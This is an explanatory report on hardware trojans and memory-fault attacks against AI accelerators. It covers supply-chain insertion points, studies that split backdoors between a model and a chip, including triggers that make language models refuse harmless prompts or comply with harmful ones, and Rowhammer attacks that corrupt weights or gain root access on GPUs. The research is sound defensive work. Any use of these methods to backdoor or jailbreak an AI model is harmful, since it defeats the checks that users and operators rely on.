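# Hardware trojans in AI accelerators and what they mean for trusting model behavior

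## How an AI chip is made and where it could be tampered with

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Engineers have studied hardware trojans for about two decades, mostly in general-purpose processors and encryption chips. They are now also a concern in AI accelerators, which are chips that do neural network arithmetic quickly, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

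A neural network consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers judge a model by its outputs, which are computed on a chip that other companies usually designed, manufactured and assembled. A tampered chip could change the outputs, leak the weights or stop working when triggered. So far, the evidence for such tampering comes from laboratories. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, found many academic examples but no confirmed case outside research.

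### What the chip does when a model answers

Inference means running a trained model on a new input. An ordinary processor, the host, receives the request, turns it into numbers and passes them to the accelerator, which already has the model's weights in its main memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the small, fast memory on a typical chip can hold, so the chip fetches and uses the weights one block at a time.

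The arithmetic itself is simple. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum:

*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)*

A common choice of *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the neuron's output is 0. If the second weight were +1, the output would be 4. A multiply-accumulate unit is a circuit that performs one multiplication and adds the product to a running total, and an accelerator has thousands of them working in parallel. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next, often after being written to main memory and read back. When the last layer finishes, the accelerator returns the result to the host. A language model typically repeats the whole pass for each word or fragment of a word it produces.

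In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey led from MIT, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out that a corrupted weight can affect every later inference request, because inference reads the weights without changing them. A chip that trains a model keeps updating the weights, so it can often recover. They also warn that someone with full control of the host may be able to read the data it sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself.

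### From specification to data center

A chip starts as a **specification** of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. Normally only the designing company's own staff work on the specification, and Sisejkovic and colleagues assume that it is sound. But Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, from a public collection of trojan examples for researchers, lists it as a point of attack. For instance, a false temperature requirement would make the chip less dependable.

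Engineers then write the design as text in a hardware description language, much as programmers write code. An employee with access to that text can edit it directly. But much of the design comes from outside as **IP cores**, ready-made circuit designs that a company buys and builds into its own chip. *An Overview of Hardware Security and Trust* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports that modern systems-on-chip combine hundreds and sometimes thousands of cores from in-house teams, vendors and open-source collections. The vendor of a core controls what goes into it, and a specialist interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* complained that buyers get little transparency about its security.

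**Design software** turns the text into a list of logic gates and then into a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The software has access to the whole design, but a corrupted tool would have to find a suitable place for a trojan automatically, in a circuit the tool's makers had never examined. Some companies give this stage to an outside design house, whose staff then have the full description and work where the owner can't see them.

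The layout goes to a **foundry**, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI accelerators, uses TSMC and Samsung, according to its *2026 Annual Report*. Foundry staff could alter the layout, or leave it alone and change the chemical treatment of existing transistors. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) notes that the customer has to trust that the design files arrive safely, that nobody tampers with the masks (the stencils for printing circuits) or the silicon wafers in transit, and that the factory follows the specified process exactly.

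Sisejkovic and colleagues score these opportunities by the effort of planting a trojan tailored to a particular design, *E = κ/τ*, and its potential impact, *I = τδ*. The value of *τ* is 1 for a trusted workplace and 2 for an untrusted one. The value of *κ* rises from 1 for source text to 5 for a finished device, as the attacker has to work backwards from less readable forms of the design. The value of *δ* is 2 if the attacker can reach the design directly and 1 otherwise. An external design house working on the source text gets an effort of 0.5 and an impact of 4, the worst combination in the study. Foundry staff altering a layout get 1.5 and 4, and a reseller who swaps finished devices gets 2.5 and 2.

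These scores are judgments about access rather than measurements. The scheme also gives a purchased core the lowest impact score, 1, when the chip's owner integrates it in-house, on the grounds that the core's vendor never touches the rest of the design. That score looks too low for an accelerator, where every weight may pass through a purchased memory controller.

**Packaging** joins the finished silicon to its connections and, in large accelerators, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same housing. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The circuits are fixed by this point, but a packaging firm could still add or substitute a component. **Testing** follows, mainly to find manufacturing faults. Trust-Hub counts it as a point of attack because a dishonest tester could make sure a trojan planted earlier goes unnoticed.

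**Firmware** is low-level software stored on a device that runs beneath the operating system and controls the hardware. The chip's designer usually writes it and continues to update it after the sale. Anyone who can get a chip to accept an altered version can change how the chip behaves without altering its circuits. Firmware vulnerabilities are common in electronics generally. Hu and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis that found them in at least 140,000 devices.

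Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on **boards** and build them into **servers**. NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among its partners for assembly, testing and packaging. A server also contains power regulators, network chips and usually a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for managing the machine remotely, which add more suppliers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends moving the supply of key data center components out of China. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), research with US Defense Department funding, companies that assemble systems have no practical way to screen incoming chips at the speed they need.

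During **delivery**, distributors, shippers and data center staff all handle the hardware and could swap or modify it. Export policy can require more handling. For example, a US license from February 2026 allows NVIDIA to send small numbers of H200 accelerators to particular customers in China if the chips are first inspected in the United States.

### Triggers, payloads and effects

Researchers describe a trojan by its trigger, which is the condition under which it acts, and its payload, which is what it does when triggered. A rare trigger keeps the payload inactive during ordinary tests, so a chip can pass them all and still contain a trojan.

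The usual classification sorts trojans by the stage at which someone inserts them, by their trigger and by their effect. The stages are specification, design, fabrication, testing, and assembly and packaging. Some trojans have no trigger and are active whenever the chip has power. Others activate in response to a condition inside the chip, such as elapsed time or temperature, or to something outside it, such as a user's input or a signal from another component.

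*TrojanLoC* (2025) uses the customary four effects, which carry over to accelerators without much trouble:

- changed function: the chip returns wrong results, so the model's answers may change;
- leaked information: weights, prompts or keys leave the chip by a path its designer did not intend;
- degraded performance: the chip runs slower, uses more power or wears out early;
- denial of service: the chip stops working, for a time or for good.

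One trojan can fall under two of these headings. For example, *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) is about tampering that ages the multiply-accumulate units early, so wrong results appear only after the chip has passed its factory tests.

What an attacker can achieve also depends on how well they know the design. Sisejkovic and colleagues separate trojans that require an understanding of the target circuit from those that anyone could insert without it. Blind insertion is always possible, but its effect is unpredictable. The trojan may do little, be easy to detect, or by chance never activate.

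Several other problems resemble trojans in their effects and call for different remedies.

| Problem | Has someone secretly altered the circuitry? | Is it deliberate? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | Yes | Yes | Replace the chip with one from a clean source |
| Design bug | No; the flaw is part of the design | No | Work around it in software, or revise the chip |
| Vendor-built remote function | No; the designer put it there | Yes | Disclosure, and controls on who may use it |
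| Firmware implant | No; the software on the chip is different | Yes | Reinstall clean firmware |
| Induced memory fault | No; stored values are different | Yes | Reload the data and protect the memory |
| Side channel | No | The leak is unintended; exploiting it is deliberate | Shielding or redesign |

A trojan is deliberate, unlike a bug or a manufacturing defect, but the chip's behavior alone may not reveal the difference. Accidental faults are also common enough that a trojan's effects could be mistaken for one. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), from a meeting on the use of AI in chip design, puts the number of defective data center chips that pass factory tests at no less than ten times the industry's target.

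Functions that the vendor builds into a chip are the hardest to classify. Some proposals for policing AI agreements would have accelerators check and report on their own workloads, an approach that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls on-chip verification. Such a function is not a trojan if the vendor discloses it, but a customer might well call it one if the vendor kept it secret. The research literature gives little help with this question because it mostly assumes that the chip's designer is honest and needs protection from suppliers. Sisejkovic and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of an honest customer and a dishonest designer, which may matter most to a government that runs its AI systems on foreign chips.

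### Where an attacker can stand

Lee and colleagues sort attacks on accelerators by how much of the hardware the defender can still trust.

An attacker with access to **off-chip parts** can reach the memory and wiring around the accelerator, but not the accelerator itself. They might read a memory module shortly after the power goes off, since the data fades slowly, or tap the connection between memory and chip. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, can work from software without physical access. High-bandwidth memory inside the chip's own package has no exposed wires to tap, so some security analyses of GPUs treat it as trusted.

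An attacker with access to on-chip structures can observe or disturb the accelerator directly. The chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing vary with the work it is doing, and this unintended leakage of information is called a side channel. Interfering with the voltage or the clock signal can cause wrong results. Most of these attacks need someone at the machine with instruments, but researchers have carried out some remotely, by using power-monitoring software or by renting space on the same reprogrammable chip as the victim.

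In both positions, the chip is still what its designer intended. **Insertion during design or manufacture** changes the chip itself, which undermines some defenses. Encrypting the off-chip memory, for example, protects weights from someone tapping the wires, but the key is on the chip, where a trojan might expose it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, associates trojans more with early design and manufacture, and side-channel analysis more with chips in use.

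### How accelerators differ from cryptographic chips

Much of what researchers know about these attacks comes from encryption chips, and not all of it applies to AI accelerators. An encryption chip usually runs one published algorithm, so an attacker knows in advance what every step should compute. Designers finish an accelerator before many of the models it will run exist, so someone who tampers with the design at that stage does not know those models' weights, layers or number format. This makes it hard to plan a change that causes a particular model to give a particular wrong answer, but the attacker could still disable the chip or corrupt its arithmetic in general.

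A model's weights are also a much larger secret than an encryption key, taking up gigabytes rather than 128 or 256 bits. An attacker who measures an accelerator's power use gets the combined signal from many units calculating at once. Lee and colleagues conclude that recovering a full set of weights this way is difficult in practice. Many attacks target coarser information, such as the number and size of a model's layers, which can still be valuable to a competitor.

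Neural networks also tolerate small random errors. A network with a few slightly wrong weights usually performs about as well as before, whereas one wrong bit in a cryptographic key ruins everything that depends on it. Flipping one of the most significant bits of a floating-point weight is an exception, because it can change the weight enormously. An attacker who wants to do damage therefore has to choose errors carefully. The tolerance for small errors may also help conceal tampering, since a slightly wrong sum often won't visibly change the answer.

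It is uncertain how far this applies to the newest hardware. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 review by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, found that security research had concentrated on GPUs. Researchers had studied TPUs little, and chips built specifically for language models, such as those from Groq and SambaNova, hardly at all.

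## Trojans that change a model's answers

An accelerator can return a wrong answer even when the model it runs is intact. One way is to swap some of the weights inside the chip, on their way to the arithmetic units. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, for example, a neuron's weighted sum is −2. If a hidden circuit replaces −1 with +1 just before the multiplication, the sum becomes 4, although the model file and the copy in main memory both still contain −1. (Changing the copy in memory would have the same effect, but doesn't require a trojan.)

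A trojan can also let the calculation finish and then change the result. An image classifier ends by giving each category a score, and the category with the highest score is its answer. Suppose a traffic-sign model gives 9 to "stop" and 4 to "right of way". A circuit that adds 10 to the "right of way" score changes the answer to "right of way", even though the chip did all the model's arithmetic correctly.

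Checking the model file reveals neither kind of tampering. The usual check compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the one the developer published. The hashes match because nobody has touched the file. The model also answers correctly when a tester runs it on a clean computer. Some software scans weights for a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, but these weights don't contain one. To detect the tampering, the tester would have to run the model on the suspect chip with an input that happens to set off the trojan.

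### A backdoor loaded after delivery

*Evil from Within*, a paper by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues from the 2024 ACSAC security conference, contains the most complete demonstration. An attacker who alters a chip's design usually can't know which models the chip will run, so the researchers built a trojan that does nothing until someone programs it after the chip is in use.

The attacker therefore needs access twice. Before or during manufacture, someone has to add the dormant circuit to the accelerator. That could be the designer, the vendor of an IP core, the foundry, or a person who intercepts the design files in transit. Later, someone has to reach a device that contains the chip, copy the model from it, work out replacement weights and load them into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach a car's chip during a routine inspection, by breaking in or remotely.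 Different people could do the two jobs without knowing the details of each other's work, and neither needs the model's training data. The attacker could put the trojan in every car and load a backdoor into only a few. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that all this takes considerable resources, and they have nation-states and multinational corporations in mind.

The researchers trained a network called VGG-16 to recognize German traffic signs. They wanted it to read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image. An accelerator has little spare memory, so the backdoor had to work with very few changed weights. Larger patterns required fewer changes. With a pattern covering 1% of the image, the best practical method needed 617 changed weights to succeed nine times out of ten. With a pattern covering 6.25%, it needed seven, but people would notice a patch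 that large more easily on a real sign.

For the hardware test, the team altered a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD. The design runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The trojan sat in the part of the accelerator that loads data from memory. When the chip loaded the targeted weights, the trojan replaced them with its own stored values. It did this every time the model ran, but the model's answer changed only if the image contained the pattern.

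The accelerator uses 8-bit numbers, so the researchers first had to quantize the model's weights, which means rounding them to a coarser scale. This alone lowered the clean model's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. With the trojan active, accuracy on ordinary images stayed at around 94%, so measuring it would not reveal the trojan. Rounding also weakened the backdoor. Changing the seven weights was no longer enough, so the researchers settled on 30, which produced the wrong answer for 78.15% of the images with the pattern. Beyond 40 changes, the rate leveled off at about 83%. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no delay.

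The paper reports that the 30 weights are 0.069% of the model's parameters. That figure matches their share of the network's last layer, which has about 44,000 weights and is the only layer the researchers modified. The whole network has millions of weights, so the true share is much smaller.

Warnecke and colleagues did not build a channel for programming the trojan in a finished chip, so their experiment leaves out that step of the attack. They loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. An ordinary chip can't be reconfigured this way, so the attacker would have to include a hidden channel in the original design. The researchers argue that the attack would also work on ordinary chips, and say Google's TPU has a similar architecture, but they didn't test one.

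When the team slightly retrained three other networks, as a software update might, backdoors of this kind still worked about 90% of the time in most cases. But the trojan acts only when the original model is running, so an update could disable it.

The abstract describes detection as "hardly possible", but the paper reports no attempt to find the altered circuit with a detection tool. It argues that the model file is clean, that no clean chip exists for comparison if the designer is the culprit, and that reconstructing a circuit from a finished chip is too slow and expensive to do for many chips. The paper does name one test that could expose the trojan, which is to compare many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantized model running in software. This might work even without the secret pattern, because the chip uses the replaced weights on every image and some of its scores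 may be slightly off even when its answer is right. Shuffling the order in which weights reach the chip would stop this trojan from finding the weights it replaces, though the circuit would still be there.

### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

A supplier who handles both the model and the chip can also split a backdoor between them, so that neither half causes a wrong answer without the other. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) edited the model slightly so that a few of its internal values become unusually high when the secret pattern is in the image. On a clean chip, this has no effect on the answer. On the tampered chip, a small circuit detects the high values and raises the score of the attacker's chosen category.

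The attacker is a company that a customer hires to put a model on a custom chip. The company might edit the customer's own model, or work with someone who has already uploaded an edited model to a public repository. Unlike the traffic-sign attack, this one changes the model file. To find the edit by comparing hashes, a customer who supplied the original would have to read the weights back from the delivered device, which the paper assumes is impractical. A customer who downloaded an already edited model has no clean original to compare it with.

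Amgain and colleagues tested the method on four standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Without the trojan, at most 0.6% of the images with the pattern were classified in the attacker's category. With it, the share was 100% for versions that relied on a single internal value and between 93% and 100% for versions that used three. The edits lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 2.8 percentage points, with the largest drop on ImageNet.

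The researchers estimated the trojan's size and power use with design software and did not manufacture it. They put the extra area at no more than 0.1%. The abstract gives the overhead as "as low as 0.01%", but in one small accelerator design the trojan raised power use by 3.4%.

The evidence for the paper's claim that the trojan is undetectable comes mostly from tests of software that examines models. Two programs that look for backdoored models failed to flag any of the edited ones. They also missed every model with an ordinary backdoor that lay entirely in the weights, so their failure is weak evidence that splitting the backdoor helps to hide it. Two other programs, which look for suspicious inputs, provide better evidence, because they caught most of the inputs that triggered the ordinary backdoor but did no better than chance on the split one. The researchers did not run logic tests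 or power measurements on the hardware, but explained why they expected both to fail. One co-author was more hopeful in an interview for Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, saying that inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behavior could together be an effective defense.

In November 2026, some of the same researchers extended the idea to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026). They again assume a supplier who prepares both the model and a custom accelerator, this time for use outside data centers. The attacker wants a whole reply that fits the prompt, so raising a single score isn't enough. The edited weights therefore contain the unwanted behavior in a form that ordinary inputs don't activate. When the chip detects the trigger, it activates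 the behavior by briefly overwriting a few of the model's internal values. The model then writes the rest of the reply without further interference.

The researchers tried to make the model do three things: make a negative remark about the topic of the prompt, refuse to answer a harmless question, and comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The table shows how often prompts containing the trigger produced the result the attacker wanted, first without the trojan and then with it.

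| Model | Negative remark | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 3.4% → 93.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.5% → 96.7% | 3.3% → 99.9% | 3.1% → 82.4% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 1.2% → 90.1% | 9.4% → 99.7% | 0% → 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE (16 billion) | 1.1% → 89.3% | 2.8% → 93.0% | 13.2% → 69.2% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 1.3% → 96.0% | 1.3% → 91.5% | 10.1% → 78.2% |

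In another version, the trigger is a word that the model writes while answering, so filtering users' prompts would not catch it. Both models tested refused more than 99% of the time after the trigger appeared. The active trojan also raised Qwen2.5's refusal rate on ordinary prompts from 10.4% to 17.4%, which an attentive customer might notice. On Llama 2 the increase was only about one percentage point.

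The circuit and these success rates come from separate experiments. The researchers built the trojan into an open-source FPGA design that runs a toy language model with 260,000 weights, less than a five-thousandth of the size of the smallest model in the table. They write that these hardware tests "validate hardware functionality rather than semantic attack success". The circuit changed the numbers it was meant to change, but no tampered accelerator produced the refusals or harmful replies. The trojan reportedly added only 4 logic blocks to a design of about 233,000, though the paper notes that such counts vary a little from run to run.

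Amgain and colleagues tested this attack against a wide range of defenses for language models. Most did poorly, but one method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs caught 93% to 97% of the harmful-compliance attacks when the altered behavior began with the first word, and 5% to 12% when it began later in the reply. The hardware evidence is again more limited. They explain why two kinds of trojan detector should miss the circuit, but they took no physical measurements. The one hardware test they describe in any detail is a simulation with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, which never set off the trojan.

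### Delayed and gradual damage

Some trojans make a model worse in general. Their makers need to know much less about the model, and sometimes nothing at all.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) studies FINN, an open-source program that takes a trained neural network and generates an accelerator for it on an FPGA. An attacker who controls part of this program, such as a dishonest developer, can make it add a trojan to the accelerators it generates. The attacker needs neither the training data nor the model, and the weights don't change.

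The trojan counts how many inputs the accelerator has processed. When the count reaches a set number, the trojan alters the scores just before the chip picks the highest one. It can do this at regular intervals or for every input from then on. FINN's check compares the accelerator's output with the original model's, but it uses a single input and resets the design each time, so the count never gets high enough to trigger the trojan.

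The team ran the tampered accelerators on a small FPGA board, with one network for handwritten digits and another for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Once active, the most damaging version assigned every image to one category. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on the digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on the photographs, which is what guessing would achieve. The mildest version lowered accuracy on the photographs by 0.9 percentage points. Speed barely changed in most versions, and power use stayed within 11 milliwatts of the clean designs.

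In these experiments, the trojan acted on the fifth input. An ordinary accuracy test, which runs hundreds or thousands of images, would have exposed most versions immediately. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a longer delay or a weaker effect, but they did not measure how well either change would hide the trojan from a longer test. They showed that the trojan gets past FINN's own check, which is weak. The trojan was also fairly large relative to the digit network's accelerator, increasing two counts of logic elements by up to 6.7% and 7.5%.

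Gradual damage is harder to attribute to an attacker, because a model's accuracy can decline for many reasons. In the 2026 conference paper *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues designed six trojans that tamper with a model's weights so that its accuracy declines over time. They used calculus to estimate how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors, then targeted the weights with the largest effect. Defenders could use the same estimates to decide which weights to protect.

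They tested the trojans on an FPGA running LeNet-5, a very small network for recognizing digits. Accuracy on the hardware fell as low as 15.2%, and the largest drop was 83.6 percentage points. The trojans added at most 136 logic elements, or about 0.30%, and less than 0.025 watts. The claim that they can evade conventional testing depends on when the accelerator is tested. IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses*, an account of the work for general readers, explains that the accelerator seems to work properly while the attack is inactive or the drift in accuracy is still tiny. Anyone who measures accuracy after it has fallen to 15% will know that something is wrong.

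*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes an attack in which a dishonest foundry or IP vendor swaps the input wires of some of the adders inside a multiplier. The swap adds no circuitry, and the multiplier still gives correct results at first because the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't change the total. But the swap puts certain transistors under strain for more of the time, so they slow down sooner than they should. Eventually some multiplications don't finish within the time the chip allows, and the results are wrong.

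Chipmakers leave a safety margin because they expect transistors to slow with age. The researchers assumed a margin large enough for four years of normal aging, and in their simulations accuracy stayed nearly constant until the tampered multipliers had used it up. Rewiring every adder in an 8-bit multiplier left 16% of all possible input pairs liable to give an error after four years, while rewiring only the slowest path through the circuit left 3%.

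After four years, the simulated loss of accuracy averaged 51% for image networks, and the worst case across all the experiments was 64%. BERT, an early transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), lost about 15% on a task that only involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. The researchers expect bigger losses on harder language tasks but did not test any. All these results depend on how well the simulation's aging model describes real chips. The attacker also cannot control which answers go wrong.

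### The distance to frontier accelerators

No published experiment has shown a trojan changing a model's answers on a data center GPU or TPU. HAMLOCK explicitly excludes commercial GPUs from its scope. Transformers have received some attention, mainly in the language-model study and the BERT simulation. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a 2026 IEEE Micro article by Dharavath and others, on trojans in transformer accelerators, as an example of work on attacks that severely reduce accuracy with little extra hardware. But all the attacks described here that ran from start to finish on a physical device involved small image classifiers on FPGAs.

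FPGAs are a reasonable stand-in for commercial accelerators in some respects, since the logic that swaps a weight or alters a score would be much the same in a chip with fixed circuits. FPGAs are also affordable, and researchers can change the design and try again within hours or days. But someone attacking a commercial accelerator has to get the change into the design before manufacture, past the company's own checks, and can't correct a mistake afterwards.

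The experiments probably understate how hard it is to make a particular model give a particular wrong answer. In the traffic-sign attack, the trojan recognized the right weights by their location in memory. For split backdoors on chips that run many models, Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls the software that assigns calculations to circuits. Neither condition is easy to meet in a large data center, where operators replace models often, spread each one over several chips and update the software that controls this placement. None of these studies tested an attack in that setting.

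Small test circuits may overstate how noticeable a trojan would be. The HAMLOCK trojan takes up the same area on any chip. It made up 0.1% of the smallest accelerator the researchers considered and less than 0.01% of the largest. A data center GPU is much bigger than any of these, so the trojan's share of the area would be even smaller, as would its relative effect on power use.

A trojan that does general damage is easier to carry over to large chips than a targeted backdoor, but it achieves less. An operator who sees a chip's error rate rising can take it out of service without knowing whether the cause was sabotage or ordinary wear. A targeted backdoor could cause harm for much longer because the model behaves normally for almost everyone, but the evidence for this attack on large accelerators is the weakest.

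## Changing a running model through memory faults and firmware

An attacker may be able to change a model's answers without a tampered chip. While a model is running, its weights are in the accelerator's main memory, where several other parts of the server can reach them. The driver, the software that lets the operating system control the GPU, sets which memory each program may use. Firmware on the GPU and the server runs beneath the driver, and the management controller can often restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. Memory cells are also packed so closely that a program can sometimes disturb data it has no permission to access.

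Like most of the trojans in the previous section, attacks through memory faults and firmware leave the model file unchanged, so its hash still matches even though users get answers from an altered model. The **integrity gap** is the difference between the model file that someone checked and the model state in memory that produces the answers.

Comparing the weights in memory with the file would reveal such a change, but not the traffic-sign trojan, which replaced weights inside the chip after they left main memory.

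### How Rowhammer works

Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row about 30 times a second or more. Each access to a row also slightly disturbs the cells nearby. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program never writes to the row that changes, so the usual rules about where each program may write don't prevent the flip.

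Researchers first reported the effect publicly in 2014, in memory for ordinary processors. Bit flips have become easier to cause as memory cells have become smaller and closer together. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite a minimum of about 139,000 accesses to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of memory, and as few as 4,800 in a newer low-power type. The graphics cards they tested typically needed about 11,000.

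Memory makers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers have found ways to evade them. Another defense is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On the NVIDIA workstation cards in these studies, it can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it may miss three. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. It is off by default on these cards, and some cloud companies leave it off.

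### One flipped bit

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with error correction (ECC) turned off. The attacker is a customer who shares the card with the victim and can run programs on it without administrator rights. They tested four memory banks, which are sections of a memory chip, for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip.

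One bit flip can be enough because a 16-bit floating-point number has an exponent that sets its scale. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and overwhelms the other terms in the sum.

The researchers tried this on five well-known image classifiers. They made 50 attempts on each, flipping a bit in a different weight every time, and reported the worst result. In these worst cases, average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. Eight attempts were usually enough to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy.

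Secondary accounts of this result differ on how far accuracy fell. Eclypsium, a security company, wrote that it fell from 80% to less than 1%, while the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* and Tom's Hardware put the final figure at 0.1%. The paper supports the lower figure. ResNet50, the most accurate of the five networks, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and to 0.02% with a different one. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The other four networks started between 57% and 77%.

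The attack also had limits. Two of the four flips the team tried on the models landed in less important bits and had almost no effect. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights, so the damage to models with those weights was limited. The attacker couldn't choose what the model would output instead, and an operator would soon notice a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong.

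More selective changes may be possible. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper by Coalson and others, describes jailbreaking language models, or getting them to comply with requests they would normally refuse, by flipping at most 25 bits. But the attacker has to flip particular bits, which is a much stricter requirement than flipping the top bit of almost any weight.

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it, and in a security notice that July recommended turning on ECC.

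### From the card to the whole machine

Three papers in 2026 described attacks on page tables instead of weights. A page table is a record, kept in the GPU's memory, of where each program's data is and what the program may access. A program that flips a bit in this record can gain access to memory that isn't its own, including the page tables. It can then read or rewrite anything on the card, so the attacker no longer has to rely on chance to flip a useful bit in a weight.

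GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and their co-authors, tested 25 cards. Bits flipped on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s and on none of eight cards from the next generation. The vulnerable cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 with GPUHammer's method. With ECC off, an ordinary user's program gained full access to both the GPU's memory and the host's. This took 63 seconds on average, not counting the earlier search for suitable flips. The researchers targeted a secret value they had placed in the host's memory and did not alter a model. NVIDIA told them that owners should make sure ECC is on.

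Wan's *GeForge* presented a similar attack that also worked on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Tom's Hardware reported 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on the A6000. The attack ended with full administrator (root) control of the host. Turning on ECC, as NVIDIA advised in 2025, was enough to stop it.

Both attacks reach the host only if its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. This unit limits the host memory that a device such as a GPU can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), the IOMMU is off by default in the server's startup settings.

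In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) obtained root access on a machine with the IOMMU on, again using an RTX A6000 with ECC off. The IOMMU still allows a GPU to write to the small areas of host memory where it leaves messages for its driver. NVIDIA's driver used some of those messages without checking them, so a compromised card could use them to corrupt the host. The researchers suggest that the driver should treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted.

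GPUBreach also attacked AI models by changing a single instruction in a mathematics library in the card's memory. The accuracy of the same five image classifiers fell to about 0.1%, while running time changed by less than 7%. The attack left the weights intact, so comparing them with the model file would not have detected it. To close the integrity gap, an operator would have to check the code in memory as well as the weights.

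The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

### Getting past error correction

By then, ECC was NVIDIA's main defense against Rowhammer, and it had been enough to stop all four attacks. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way past it in *GPUThor*. They hammered the memory much harder. With ECC off, this produced 73,000 to 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 per gigabyte in GPUHammer.

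With so many flips, some landed in the same block. The team found 387 blocks with two flipped bits, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two blocks with three, which it can miss.

They then repeated the test with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other cards did not offer the option. The A6000 crashed about once an hour. At typical repair times, a server under this attack would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

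The researchers also obtained root access on the host with ECC on. After the card detects an error it can't repair, it keeps running for about ten milliseconds, which was long enough to use the corrupted data. This version requires the IOMMU to be off. The version that uses three bit flips works with the IOMMU on and doesn't crash the card. Finding suitable bits on a particular card took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The researchers assume an attacker who has sole use of the machine but lacks administrator rights.

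The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gives root access on four cards with ECC enabled, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a new security notice on August 21. The attack code was due to become public on November 15.

### Graphics memory and data center memory

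All five attacks succeeded on cards with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. The largest AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and none of these teams flipped a bit in it.

| Cards tested | Type of memory | Did bits flip? |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Graphics | Yes, on nearly every card |
| RTX 3060 | Graphics | Yes |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), A10 | Graphics | No |
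| RTX 4090, L4, L40 and newer workstation cards | Graphics | No |
| A30, A100 | High-bandwidth | No |

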